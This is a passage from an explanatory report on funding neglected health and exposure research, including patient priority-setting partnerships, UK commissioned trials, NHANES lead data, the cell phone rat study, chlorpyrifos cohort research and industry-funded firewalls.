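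A mismatch is also likely even in a well-run research system, because partnerships discard questions that researchers have already answered, so their lists lean towards neglected topics. Someone who knows that companies run hundreds of drug trials may sensibly ask for a trial of physiotherapy next, without wanting drugs to fall to 18 per cent of all research. The figures show roughly how patients and clinicians would spend the next pound, not how they would divide the whole budget.

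That is still useful to a funder, and later work suggests that the first 14 partnerships were not unusual. *Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research* (Levelink, Voigt‐Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020) reviewed 34 priority lists, half of them from the Alliance. Only 25 of the 331 top priorities were specifically about medication, though another 45 were about which treatment works best, and some of those would involve drugs. *Priorities for Health and Care Research* (Crocker, Ogden and Moore, 2023) classified priorities that partnerships published between 2016 and 2020. The British priorities contrasted starkly with how British funders had spent their money over an equivalent period.

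### How a partnership picks ten questions

Anyone with a connection to a condition can start a partnership, but they have to find the money for it. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), Britain's main public funder of health research, pays for the Alliance's coordinating staff, who filled two and a half full-time posts in 2020. It does not usually pay for the partnerships, so charities and other organisations do. A company that could profit from the results is not allowed to contribute.

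Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, set out eight steps:

1. The organisers form a steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, with an adviser from the Alliance.
2. They run a survey that asks people what they would like research to answer.
3. They sort the replies and merge similar ones into a longlist of 40 to 70 questions.
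4. They check that nobody has already answered these, and a second survey cuts the list to 20 or 30.
5. Patients, carers and clinicians meet at a workshop and choose the final ten.
6. The partnership publishes the final ten and the shortlist.
7. It tries to persuade funders and researchers to take the questions up.
8. It keeps track of what happens to them.

The Alliance added the last two steps later than the others, and in 2020 they were still less developed.

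For the check in step four, the first 14 partnerships counted a question as unanswered if no reliable systematic review from the past three years dealt with it, or if such a review left the answer uncertain. The organisers judged uncertainty by the review's confidence interval. In an invented example, a review estimates that a cream reduces flare-ups of eczema by 10 per cent, but the data fit anything from a 25 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. The interval includes "no effect", so the question stays on the list. If the interval excluded "no effect", someone with clinical knowledge still had to confirm that the difference was big enough to matter. The rule is a little crude, because it would also keep a question that a huge trial had settled by showing two treatments to be almost exactly equal, since even a very narrow interval centred on zero includes zero.

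The final workshop uses the nominal group technique. Participants split into small groups, discuss the shortlisted questions and rank them. The organisers add up the ranks from all the groups, move people into new groups at least once, and start the next round from the combined ranking. After up to three rounds, all the participants review the result together and agree on ten questions.

Crowe and colleagues say these discussions are often emotive and that facilitators use time pressure to bring each group to a consensus. People who are tired and short of time may settle for a list that none of them would have written. Because each round starts from the combined ranking, a question that matters a great deal to a few people is hard to move up the list. Reshuffling the groups helps, since one forceful consultant can sway only a few of them. The earlier survey also helps, because participants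 can see how many more people voted. Running two workshops on the same shortlist with different people would show how much the final ten depends on who takes part.

The cystic fibrosis partnership's numbers give a sense of how many questions drop out during the process. Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that clogs the lungs and gut with thick mucus. The partnership published ten research priorities in 2018. Over the next few years, many patients gained access to modulators, drugs that help the faulty protein behind the disease work better, so the organisers repeated the exercise in 2021 and 2022. *A refresh of the top 10 research priorities in cystic fibrosis*, by Rowbotham, Smith and colleagues, reported the results in the journal *Thorax*.

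| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| New questions from the first survey | 971 |
| Within the partnership's scope | 821 |
| After merging similar questions | 59 |
| After removing three that research had already answered | 56 |
| After adding 15 questions from the 2018 exercise, for the second survey | 71 |
| Sent to the workshop | 17 |
| Chosen | 10 |

Of the 1,370 people who answered the first survey, 36 per cent had cystic fibrosis, 38 per cent were family or friends, and 26 per cent were health professionals or researchers. In the second survey, 1,417 people ranked their top ten questions. The organisers then took the top ten from each of the three groups and the top five from patients without access to modulators. These 35 choices included only 17 different questions, so the groups agreed a good deal. Four of the final ten had also been on the 2018 list.

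Merging reduced the number of questions the most. Each merged question combined 14 of the original ones on average, and merged questions tend to be broad. The first priority on the 2018 list, for example, was to find effective ways of simplifying the burden of treatment for people with cystic fibrosis, which could lead to dozens of quite different studies. People can easily agree on a broad question, but whoever writes the grant application then makes much of the real choice about what to study.

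People who fill in online surveys about research are not a random sample of patients, and Rowbotham and colleagues concede that their respondents may not represent everyone with the disease. The proportion not taking modulators was similar, however, at 36 to 38 per cent in the surveys and about 32 per cent on the British patient register. Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024) note in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* that some other partnerships have reported problems with inclusivity. All 34 lists that Levelink and colleagues reviewed came from Western countries.

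The ban on commercial money is a weaker protection than it first appears, because it covers a partnership's budget but not the people who run it. The overall lead of the cystic fibrosis refresh declared a research award, paid to the University of Nottingham, from Vertex, a company that makes modulators. One award is unlikely to have swayed 1,417 voters, and the organisers did not invite industry researchers to take part.

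The eight steps don't include estimating what a study would cost or how likely it is to produce a clear answer. If patients ranked the comparison of drugs A and B first, a funder would know that they wanted the answer but would still have to work out whether it was worth £10 million. A partnership therefore meets only part of the standard set out earlier for undone science. The participants compare questions openly, and most of them would benefit from the answers, but they don't compare the questions with other uses of the same money.

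### What became of the lists

Rowbotham and colleagues credit the first cystic fibrosis list with at least £23 million of research funding in Britain. They trace two projects directly to the list: a trial of simpler treatment, and a research programme on stomach pain, bloating and nausea, the subject of the list's second question.

Most lists do less well. Tatum followed up 525 questions from the partnerships' final lists for an Oxford master's dissertation, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, apparently finished by early 2023. Seventeen per cent of the questions had led to funded research that was under way or complete. The figure rose to 45 per cent when also counting such things as a funded doctorate or a funder's brief inviting proposals.

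These figures probably understate how much research will eventually follow from the lists. Tatum reused classifications from Crocker's project, which covered lists published between 2016 and 2020, so some of the questions had had only a few years to attract a grant. The figures probably also overstate the lists' influence, because researchers would have studied some of the questions anyway. A better test would compare the final ten with the shortlisted questions that just missed, much as evaluators of grants track applicants who narrowly lost. Tatum did find that questions nearer the top of a list were more likely to lead to funded research. Funders may have paid attention to the ranking, but researchers may already have had the top questions in mind.

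Questions were also more likely to get funding if they named all four parts of a conventional trial: the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. An example is "Do people with this condition have fewer hospital admissions on drug A than on drug B?" This supports the complaint that many priorities are too vague to fund. It also means that the questions most likely to be funded are those that resemble the trials researchers already run, although the process is meant to bring in different questions.

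Research on children's cancer has the same problem. In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance...*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) matched 452 British studies to the 23 questions from a partnership's final workshop. The studies, supported by 30 funders between January 2020 and July 2025, were worth £113 million. Those that addressed the first priority, finding effective and kinder treatments, as a primary or secondary aim received £94 million. Five priorities received nothing. One of these was how to make hospital a better experience, with better food, internet, toys and open visiting. It was the children's first choice and came sixth on the final list.

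All 452 studies matched at least one priority, but this is weak evidence of success. Three quarters of them were pre-clinical, such as laboratory work on how tumours develop, and almost any study of that kind is in some sense a search for better treatment. The period also began in the year the partnership launched its survey, so the earliest grants can't have been a response to its list.

A hospital can buy toys and improve its internet connection without waiting for a study, so the neglect of the children's first choice is less of a concern. It is harder to excuse the lack of money for another of the five, about the long-term effects of the antibiotics, painkillers and laxatives that children may take during cancer treatment. That question needs research, and the makers of such drugs have little reason to pay for it.

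Other fields show similar gaps. Bish and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of palliative care in which the top priority of 11, care outside normal working hours, ranked ninth for direct funding. It is hard to check how common such gaps are because large health funders in Britain, Canada and the United States do not appear to report what share of their research addresses patients' priorities, according to *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care*.

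Staley and colleagues looked for explanations by interviewing 20 people who had led partnerships, taken part in them or worked with their lists. Researchers tended to use a priority to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. The interviewers heard of nobody who had changed their plans to take up a priority, or dropped a project because it wasn't on a list. Only three of the interviewees were researchers who had used a list without helping to write it, so this is weak evidence about researchers in general. However, the interviewers had no obvious motive to criticise the partnerships, since both had long experience of supporting them.

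Some interviewees worried that researchers would make a favourite project seem to fit a broad priority, and charities weren't sure how their reviewers checked the fit. *More than a Top 10* (Staley and Crowe, 2019), a longer report on the same interviews, warns that funders may also use the lists to justify what they had already planned to do.

A trial of breathing exercises for asthma is probably the clearest case of a partnership changing what researchers studied. Stephen Holgate, who chaired the UK Respiratory Research Collaborative, said that without the asthma partnership nobody would have identified so much enthusiasm for breathing exercises as a subject. Crowe and colleagues report that the trial got its funding as a result. Holgate's view is one person's judgement, but he was well placed to know what respiratory researchers had been planning, and no drug company would have paid to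 test a breathing exercise.

By contrast, the patient organisation that led the partnership on chronic Lyme disease, a condition whose origin and treatment doctors dispute, could not recruit a single clinical researcher to the steering group. Its leader told Staley and colleagues that some researchers seemed to feel the exercise "shouldn't even be happening". Seven years later, no research in Britain had addressed the partnership's priorities, although other countries had shown some interest. The researchers may have had good scientific reasons for staying away, or they may have been defending an established view. A partnership cannot settle which, because its method depends on patients and clinicians agreeing that there is something to find out.

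More ordinary obstacles can also keep a list's priorities from being researched. One interviewee had led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. Eczema had a national society to keep pressing for research, but cellulitis had no organisation of its own, and too few people were willing to carry on the work once the list was out. Steering groups were sometimes exhausted by then, and their funding had ended. Some charities invited proposals on their priorities but received few good ones, because the field lacked researchers with the right skills or an interest in the work.

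A network of children's emergency doctors in Britain and Ireland avoided most of these difficulties. In 2015 it published priorities based on 60 questions from its members, and it has since addressed most of them in studies across many hospitals. The doctors who chose the questions could also do the research. But no patients or families took part, and members may have favoured their own research interests.

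### Putting a budget behind the questions

A funder can give patients' questions some of the same advantage by commissioning studies of them. Evidence for this predates most of the partnerships. In *Descriptive survey of non-commercial randomised controlled trials in the United Kingdom, 1980-2002*, Chalmers, Rounding and Lock found 1,464 trials that British public bodies and charities had funded. The Medical Research Council, a public funder, had supported 323 of them and medical charities 371. Both mainly chose among researchers' proposals. The health service's own research programmes and the health departments had supported the other 770, and much of that research was commissioned.

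The Medical Research Council and the charities mostly funded drug trials, and cancer was by far the most common disease studied. The health service's trials covered more diseases and more kinds of treatment, including education, psychological therapy, social care and the organisation of services. Chalmers and colleagues think commissioning explains the difference. It may not explain all of it, because a health service has an interest in how care is organised and might have favoured such trials under any system. But all three groups of funders drew on British researchers, so a shortage of people able to run these trials can't have been the main obstacle.

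One of the programmes in the survey was Health Technology Assessment, now part of the NIHR. "Technology" here includes any kind of treatment or way of giving care. The government set up the programme in 1993 to be "needs-led", and the programme specified the questions for its trials itself, which was unusual at the time (Young, Milne and colleagues, 2011, *Research to meet the needs of the NHS*). *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* covers 51 of the trials the programme published up to May 2008. The most common subjects were service delivery (22 per cent) and surgery (16 per cent).

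Hammond, McAuley and colleagues describe the commissioning process in *Commissioned vs. researcher-led research*. The programme invites experts and the public to suggest topics, ranks them, and turns the top-ranked ones into commissioning briefs. A brief often specifies the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes, and research teams then compete to do the study. Someone is therefore responsible for making a vague priority precise, a step that partnerships tend to leave out.

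The programme also takes researchers' own proposals, but it commissions some studies that other funders seem unlikely to commission. In NIHR's *Return to standing after a fall* (2025), it asked for a study of how to train older people to get up after a fall. People who fall and cannot get up risk hypothermia, dehydration and pressure sores. More than half of ambulance call-outs to older adults after a fall may be for people who only need help getting up. Nobody can patent a way of getting up, and an ambulance service that paid for the study would share the benefit with every other service. The programme also asked for evidence on cost-effectiveness, which PCORI's policy rules out.

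The NIHR has also looked for questions in treatment guidelines. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes the guidelines for England, lists the gaps it finds in the evidence. According to NICE's *Better research, faster*, the NIHR has spent more than £131 million on studies of those gaps since 2002. Some of the people GAO consulted wanted much the same arrangement for PCORI, with guideline writers waiting for the results.

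Partnerships now have a similar route to funding. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* says the Health Technology Assessment programme continuously invites studies that address their priorities. One round covers palliative care, including how to help people die well at home and how to support those who live alone. The call was still open in July 2026, according to Fuse's *Funding opportunities*. It reserves a place for patients' questions in a commissioning budget, but researchers still decide which to answer and how.

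Commissioning can go wrong when a funder words its call for research poorly. One charity told Staley and colleagues that a funder had written a call on one of its partnership's priorities without speaking to anyone involved. The call was so badly worded that nobody could put together a proposal, and the question went unfunded. In another case, the NIHR responded to a priority about continence problems in disabled children by asking for a survey of what the health service did. Parents pointed out that this would miss everything families did for themselves. They worked with researchers on a proposal that included families' own efforts, and it won. Two of the parents became co-investigators.

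*Quality and costs of commissioned vs. researcher-led NIHR research* (Hammond, Hay and Vasconcelos, 2025) compared 30 commissioned trials with 52 that researchers had proposed. The average grant was about £1.4 million in both groups. The main results of 29 of the commissioned trials and 49 of the others appeared in journals outside the NIHR, so commissioning did not lead to more unfinished or unpublished studies. But the commissioned trials appeared in much less prestigious journals. The average impact factor, which measures how often researchers cite a journal's articles, was 41 for the commissioned trials and 111 for the others.

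The gap is a poor measure of value to patients. Editors of a leading journal may have little interest in a trial about getting up after a fall, however useful the answer is to ambulance crews. Commissioned trials may also tackle harder questions in neglected fields. But some of the briefs may be poor, and researchers who want the money have a reason not to tell the funder that its question is badly framed or impossible to answer.

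Evidence about the use of results is more encouraging. *The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes* includes nine health technology assessment programmes from several countries. In the median programme, 77 per cent of projects had a demonstrable effect on policy, compared with 35 per cent across all 31 studies that reported such a figure. Most of the projects in the nine programmes were reviews of existing evidence, usually requested by officials who were deciding what to pay for. A Dutch programme that consisted mostly of trials, many of them on topics proposed by researchers, did less well, although its evaluators checked soon after the trials had ended. The high figure therefore owes a lot to officials having requested the reviews to inform their decisions, and a funder of long trials probably won't match it.

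Commissioning programmes have not always lasted. Between 1991 and 2002, 84 per cent of the trials funded by the health service or the Department of Health came through programmes that stopped commissioning between 1999 and 2002. Some of these were always fixed-term, but a reorganisation of the health service abruptly ended the regional ones. The Health Technology Assessment programme continued. Chalmers and colleagues point out that the regional programmes had been especially useful for small pilot studies. One of them funded an early comparison of two treatments for a burst aneurysm in the brain, clipping it shut in surgery or threading a coil into it through a blood vessel. The results justified a large trial funded by the Medical Research Council, which found that the coil had a substantial advantage.

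## What has publicly funded research on harmful exposures achieved?

Exposure research measures people's exposure to things such as chemicals, radiation or polluted air, and how it affects them. Companies have even less reason to pay for it than for the trial of drugs A and B, which could have won new customers for one of the drugs' makers. Research on a solvent would not win its maker new customers, because customers already assume the solvent is safe.

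Suppose, using invented figures, that a solvent will earn its maker £200 million over ten years and has a 10 per cent chance of harming people. A reliable study costs £2 million. Sales stay the same if the study finds the solvent harmless, but the maker loses the £200 million if it finds harm, so paying for the study costs the maker £22 million on average. If a harmful solvent would do £1 billion of damage over those ten years, finding out in time would save the public £100 million on average. The factories that use the solvent have no more reason than the maker to investigate, since a ban would force them to buy a more expensive substitute. The people who breathe it may not know they are exposed, and no single family can notice a slight rise in disease.

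The law makes companies test some products, including pesticides, but a company that pays for its own tests has a reason to prefer results that make its product look safe. Industry money has sometimes paid for more independent work, such as the Health Effects Institute's studies of air pollution and the C8 Science Panel's investigation of a chemical from a Teflon factory. The US government has also funded research that has measured chemicals in the population's blood and urine, tested substances that anyone may nominate, and followed the children of exposed communities for decades.

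### Measuring lead in the blood

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) examines a sample of people chosen to represent the American population. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (2022), an advocacy group, blood and urine from about 8,000 children and adults provide national estimates of exposure to more than 300 chemicals. Because the survey is routine, it can detect changes in exposure that nobody had thought to study.

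Its best-known success concerns lead, which refiners used to add to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Federal rules began to reduce the amount in the 1970s. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead in American petrol fell by 50 per cent and the lead in people's blood fell by 37 per cent, according to a paper by Joseph Annest and colleagues summarised by the Cry Wolf Project (1983), an archive on the history of regulation. If nothing else had changed and blood lead rose and fell in proportion to exposure, petrol would have accounted for about three quarters of the lead in people's blood. This crude estimate is probably too high, because people were also getting less lead from other sources.

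In 1982 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead cut the permitted amount by about 90 per cent, and its analysis relied partly on the survey's blood measurements.

The CDC, the federal public health agency that runs the survey, used it to report in 1994 that average blood lead had fallen by 78 per cent between 1978 and 1991, to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. Young children started from a higher level. Our World in Data's *Many countries have achieved an impressive reduction in lead poisoning* gives an average of 15 micrograms for children aged one to five in 1978, more than four times the level the CDC now wants every child to stay below.

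The CDC attributed most of the fall to the removal of lead from petrol and other sources. A survey can't prove this on its own, but the fall was about the same for rich and poor, inside and outside cities, and across ages, as would be expected from removing something nearly everyone breathed. Lead paint, by contrast, mainly affects people in older homes.

The survey does well on the tests of additionality and use, because no refiner had a reason to pay for these measurements and regulators used them. But it had an advantage with lead, because other research had already shown that lead was poisonous. Since the survey measures exposure, it may show that most people have a less familiar chemical in their blood without showing whether it harms them.

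### Letting anyone nominate a substance

The National Toxicology Program, a partnership of federal health agencies, tests whether substances are harmful, often using laboratory animals. The government set it up in 1978 after two decades of growing concern about chemicals. Wolfe, Walker and colleagues (2026) report in *The National Toxicology Program* that the program has studied more than 2,800 substances nominated by the public, government agencies and other organisations.

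The National Toxicology Program's *Nomination of Substances for Toxicological Studies* (2006) describes how nominations worked at the time. Anyone could nominate a substance, including private citizens, trade unions and companies, and the programme would consider the nomination even if the nominator lacked the resources to supply background data. Staff first checked whether other scientists had already studied the substance adequately. A committee from several agencies then reviewed the nomination, and the programme published a preliminary recommendation for public comment. Outside scientists discussed it at an open meeting. Finally, an executive committee of agency officials recommended approving, refusing or delaying the study.

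The programme gave the most weight to possible harm to people, based on how many were exposed and how suspicious the substance looked. It also considered whether the law already required a company to do the testing, which helps avoid paying for work that would happen anyway.

This nearly meets the standard set out earlier for undone science, since the comparison was public and the people deciding did not sell the substances. In practice, though, federal agencies made most of the nominations. Selection also didn't guarantee a prompt study, because the programme carried out studies "as time and resources permit".

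### Mobile phones: from nomination to dispute

In May 1999 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which shares responsibility for phone safety, nominated cell phone radiation for study by the National Toxicology Program. Many people were using phones, and little was known about the effects of decades of use. The final reports came out in November 2018, nineteen and a half years later. According to the programme's *Cell Phone Radio Frequency Radiation*, the study itself took about ten years and cost $30 million. Microwave News (2018), a newsletter on radiation and health, calls the project, led by John Bucher, the largest in the programme's history.

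The researchers spent much of the time on equipment. They wanted to expose unrestrained animals to a steady dose over their whole bodies, so engineers designed chambers that reflected the radio waves evenly. Pilot studies then established how much radiation the animals could absorb without overheating. In the main study, the researchers exposed rats and mice to the radiation for about two years, and pathologists examined 40 tissues from nearly 3,000 animals.

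The programme grades its evidence of cancer as clear, some, equivocal or none. It found clear evidence linking the radiation to malignant heart tumours in male rats, and some evidence for tumours of the brain and adrenal glands. The evidence was equivocal in female rats and in mice of both sexes. About 2 per cent of male rats developed the heart tumours at a lower dose and 5 to 6 per cent at a higher one.

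Bucher said he and his colleagues believed the link in male rats was real, but they also warned against applying the results directly to people. A phone exposes one part of the body, whereas these animals absorbed radiation all over, for longer. The programme describes the highest dose, 6 watts per kilogram, as four times the maximum for people. That is roughly right for the limit on the part of the body beside the phone, but the dose was 75 times the whole-body limit of 0.08 watts per kilogram.

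Critics also question the result in rats. *Controversy in Electromagnetic Safety* points out that none of the unexposed males developed the heart or brain tumour, although the usual rates are about 1.3 and 2 per cent. That would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Also, only 28 per cent of the unexposed males survived to the end, compared with at least half of the exposed males, and these tumours tend to appear late in life. The programme attributes the difference in survival to the exposed males having less of the kidney disease that often kills ageing rats, but it is not sure why they had less.

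Defenders point to an Italian study at the Ramazzini Institute. *Risks to Health and Well-Being From Radio-Frequency Radiation Emitted by Cell Phones* reports that male rodents given the study's highest dose developed more heart tumours of the same type, though all its doses were far lower than those in the American study.

Researchers in Japan and Korea then tried to reproduce the American result, using the same strain of rat and one of the same phone signals. *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity* (Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues, 2026) describes the Japanese half. Male rats received 4 watts per kilogram for more than 18 hours a day, from before birth until age two. The researchers avoided the highest American dose because it had warmed the rats slightly, and the warming itself might have affected tumours.

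| Male rats | United States | Japan | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose (watts per kilogram) | 1.5, 3 and 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Alive at the end, unexposed | 28% | 43% | Little difference between the groups |
| Alive at the end, exposed | 50% or more | 65% | Little difference between the groups |
| Heart tumours | None in unexposed rats, 5–6% at a high dose | 1 of 70 unexposed, 1 of 68 exposed | No significant increase |

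In *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026), the Australian radiation regulator ARPANSA treats these results as strong evidence against the American finding. Three scientists replied in July 2026 that the design had biased the new studies towards finding no effect, according to Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026). The new studies used small groups and a single dose, so they cannot show whether tumours increase with the dose.

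The complaint about group size is partly justified. If the true rate of heart tumours at this dose were 5 per cent, a group of 68 rats would have three or four on average, with about a 14 per cent chance of one or none. ARPANSA concedes that groups of 70 may be too small to detect rare cancers reliably. But the American finding is also based on a small number of tumours, and two careful attempts to repeat it have failed, so the case for a real effect in rats is weaker than it was in 2018.

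The best evidence on whether radiofrequency radiation harms people comes from human studies. ARPANSA cites reviews commissioned by the World Health Organization that found no association between this radiation and any cancer. The National Toxicology Program notes that some studies have reported more brain tumours among heavy mobile phone users, although the increases were not consistent.

The programme fulfilled one important duty of a public funder by finishing a large study and publishing results that were awkward for a powerful industry, but it was much too slow. The animals received signals from second- and third-generation phones, and newer networks were in use by the time the reports appeared. The programme later ran some short follow-up studies, found them harder and more expensive than expected, and now plans no more.

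Political leaders have since reopened the question. By January 2026 the FDA had removed web pages that played down the risk, according to Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., shifts focus to questioning whether cell phones are safe*. A health department spokesman told reporters that the pages contained old conclusions and that the department was studying gaps in knowledge. The department had not said who would lead that work, according to Advisory Board (2026), a health care research firm. The Japanese results also appeared that month.

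### The children of the Salinas Valley

Researchers may not deliberately expose pregnant women to pesticides, as they can rats, so to learn how pesticides affect children they have to find families who are already exposed and persuade them to take part for many years. Some do this through community-based participatory research, in which the people affected help run the study, for instance by shaping its questions, collecting samples or deciding how to share the results. The Louisiana residents with their buckets did something similar with little help from a university.

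The EPA and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of the NIH, jointly funded a network of children's environmental health centres at universities. The network included CHAMACOS, a cohort study of farmworker families in California's Salinas Valley. A team from the University of California, Berkeley, recruited pregnant women, collected information on their health and surroundings, and followed their children for about twenty years (Harvard's Emmett Environmental Law and Policy Clinic, 2021).

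The families contributed mainly by continuing to come back, which a study of this kind depends on. Local people also did some of the research. In one project, published in 2016, teenagers from the area helped design and run a trial in which 100 girls switched to cosmetics without certain suspect chemicals. After three days, the levels of those chemicals in their urine had fallen by a quarter to a half.

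The pesticide research concerned organophosphates, a class of insecticides that includes chlorpyrifos, which farmers have used since 1965 on crops such as soybeans, apples and citrus fruit. In 2011 the Berkeley researchers reported that seven-year-olds whose mothers had the highest levels of organophosphate residues in their urine during pregnancy scored about seven IQ points lower, on average, than those whose mothers had the lowest.

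The result was observational, so some other difference between the families might explain part of it. CHAMACOS also measured residues left by many organophosphates. According to an EPA document released in a lawsuit, only one of the three American cohorts on the subject, at Columbia University in New York, measured chlorpyrifos itself. The agency partly funded all three. CHAMACOS is therefore good evidence for concern about organophosphates as a class, but weaker evidence about any single one.

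### What regulators did with the evidence

The cohorts influenced regulation mainly through a safety margin. To set a limit, regulators usually take a dose that causes no detectable harm in animals and divide it by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. A 1996 American law requires dividing by another ten to protect children, unless reliable data show that a smaller factor is safe. Doubt about the effect on children's brains was a reason to keep this extra factor, and the EPA kept it in 2016.

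EPA's history of the case, *Chlorpyrifos*, shows how long the rest took. Manufacturers agreed to end most household uses in 2000. Environmental groups petitioned for a ban on food uses in 2007, and the agency proposed one in 2015 because it could not find the pesticide safe once it counted residues in drinking water. In 2016 the agency treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, but in 2017, under a new administration, it refused the petition on the grounds that the science on brain development was unresolved.

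The manufacturer and its allies made several objections:

- **The data were not open to inspection.** The agency asked the Columbia researchers for the data file behind their papers. According to EPA's *Columbia Center for Children’s Environmental Health (CCCEH) Epidemiology Data Acquisition*, they met officials but did not agree to hand it over.
- **The centres were not neutral.** The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA Chooses Scientific Approach on Chlorpyrifos*, from a free-market think tank, compares Columbia's centre to an activist organisation and calls its study too weak to use.
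- **The company's own tests were reassuring.** Dow, the main manufacturer, maintained that approved uses left wide margins of safety, and it had funded several studies that supported this.
- **The limits were stricter than necessary.** Growers' groups and another manufacturer, Gharda, challenged the extra safety factor and the drinking water assessment. EPA (2022) records these objections, which the agency rejected.

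The complaint about Columbia's data is the most serious, because a regulator has good reason to give less weight to an analysis it cannot check. Privacy is hard to protect in a small group of families, but letting officials examine the data under supervision can often reduce the risk. A public funder could have settled this at the start by making such access a condition of the grant.

Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford, reviewed many of Dow's studies with colleagues and told PBS that they contained dozens of mistakes, all in industry's favour. The PBS report, *The EPA isn't taking its own advice on a pesticide*, also includes Dow's defence. Another group, led by Axel Mie, re-examined the raw data from animal tests that Dow had sponsored. Truthout's *Industry Studies Show Bias and Misleading Conclusions on Widely Used Insecticide* quotes the senior author, Philippe Grandjean, as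 concluding that the tests could not show that chlorpyrifos was safe for the brain.

The legal standard also weakens the industry's case, because the EPA can allow residues on food only if it is reasonably certain that they do no harm. Doubts about the Columbia study therefore do not by themselves make the pesticide acceptable. In April 2021 a federal appeals court found the agency's refusal arbitrary, and that August the agency revoked permission for residues on all food.

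Growers and a manufacturer sued, and in November 2023 a different appeals court overturned the ban. The court's main objection was that the agency had earlier identified 11 crops on which use might be safe, and should have considered keeping those uses instead of banning everything. The undated *Letter to EPA Administrator Zeldin on Chlorpyrifos Accessibility* from Rep. Fischbach's office, in which members of Congress ask for better access to the pesticide, describes the decision more broadly, as a victory for the science.

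The agency then proposed limiting chlorpyrifos to the 11 crops in certain states, which EPA (2024) estimates could reduce annual use by 70 per cent. Use on other food crops became illegal by July 2025, but in September the agency had still not finalized its rule on residues. In May 2025 the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, went further and agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025). But the agreement includes 22 exemptions, each lasting five years, according to COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*, and the United States has never ratified the treaty.

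The research eventually helped to reduce exposure, but only after a petition, two court cases and about two decades. By then the EPA had stopped funding the centres. Common Dreams (2019) reported the decision and quoted Kathleen Rest of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, who saw it as part of a pattern of favouring industry. Whatever the motive, cutting off a cohort study is especially wasteful because researchers cannot later collect the data they missed during a child's adolescence, whereas a laboratory can repeat a rat study.

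### The National Children's Study

Congress authorised a far larger cohort in 2000. The National Children's Study was to follow 100,000 American children from before birth to age 21 and measure how a broad range of environmental and biological factors affected their health. The NIH closed it in December 2014, before the main study had begun. Undark's *The Death of a Study* (2016) puts the cost at $1.3 billion and concludes that the study produced little useful information.

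By then the preliminary work had involved a little over 5,500 children, according to GEN's *NIH Shuts Down Children's Health and the Environment Study*. The spending comes to more than $200,000 per child. The same money would have paid for about 43 studies the size of the mobile phone project.

The reviewers who advised the NIH objected to the study's design, not to the importance of its questions. In a report quoted in The Hospitalist, they called the method of choosing families "overly complex" and the overall design incomplete after years of effort. They could find no manual of standard procedures, though the main study was due to start in 2015. They concluded that it was not feasible as designed, especially with a shrinking budget. An earlier review by the National Academy of Sciences had raised concerns about methods and management, and people interviewed by Undark also described deep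 disagreements among the scientists about how to run the study.

The National Children's Study's size made each of these problems worse. CHAMACOS could concentrate on one valley and a few kinds of exposure. The National Children's Study was supposed to represent every American child and cover almost every influence on health, so its planners had no easy way to leave anything out. It would certainly have passed the test of additionality, since no company would have paid for it, but it almost completely failed to finish and publish its research.

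The reviewers advised the NIH to pursue the same goals with cheaper designs, as COSSA's *NIH Discontinues the National Children’s Study* reports. The agency's later programme, ECHO, combines records from dozens of existing cohorts instead of recruiting 100,000 new families.

### Who still pays

Unlike PCORI, these programmes have no levy or trust fund and depend on what Congress gives them each year. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of NIEHS, which houses the National Toxicology Program, by 35 per cent, from $913.8 million to $594.1 million. Both chambers of Congress instead proposed keeping it at about $914 million (Woychik, 2025, *Report to the National Advisory Environmental Health Sciences Council*). The EPA, which had helped pay for the children's centres, has been closing its research office.

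The National Toxicology Program is also changing how it works. NIEHS has historically provided most of its staff and facilities. Wolfe and colleagues, who include the programme's director, write that the three core agencies will continue to conduct studies but, for new projects, will look for agencies willing to "voluntarily use their own resources". Members of the public can still suggest substances, but whether a substance is studied may now depend on finding an agency that can fund the work.

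## Can an industry pay for research without choosing the questions?

Most of the exposure research described so far depended on budgets that Congress sets each year. It seems fair that the companies whose products are under study should pay to find out what those products do, but they may use the money to steer the work. A firewall is a set of rules that prevents funders from choosing the research questions, the researchers or which findings are published.

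The four arrangements below suggest a firewall can work, since each took money from an industry or its customers and spent it on research that could hurt sales. But in three of the four, public officials later cut, paused or diverted the money, and rules against industry interference did little to stop them.

| | Health Effects Institute | Italy's drug levy | C8 Science Panel | California's tobacco programme |
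|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The EPA and vehicle makers, in roughly equal shares | Drug companies | DuPont | Smokers, through a cigarette tax |
| Is payment compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes, under a court settlement | Yes |
| Who sets the questions | A research committee, after consulting the sponsors | The medicines agency | The settlement | The university, within limits set by law |
| Who picks the researchers | The research committee, with the board's approval | The medicines agency | Lawyers for both sides, jointly | The university, on scientific merit |
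| Who controls publication | The institute, which publishes every result | The researchers | The panel | The researchers |
| Can the payer stop? | Yes, when funding comes up for renewal | Only by ceasing to promote drugs | No | No, but legislators can redirect the money |

### Why carmakers wanted an independent institute

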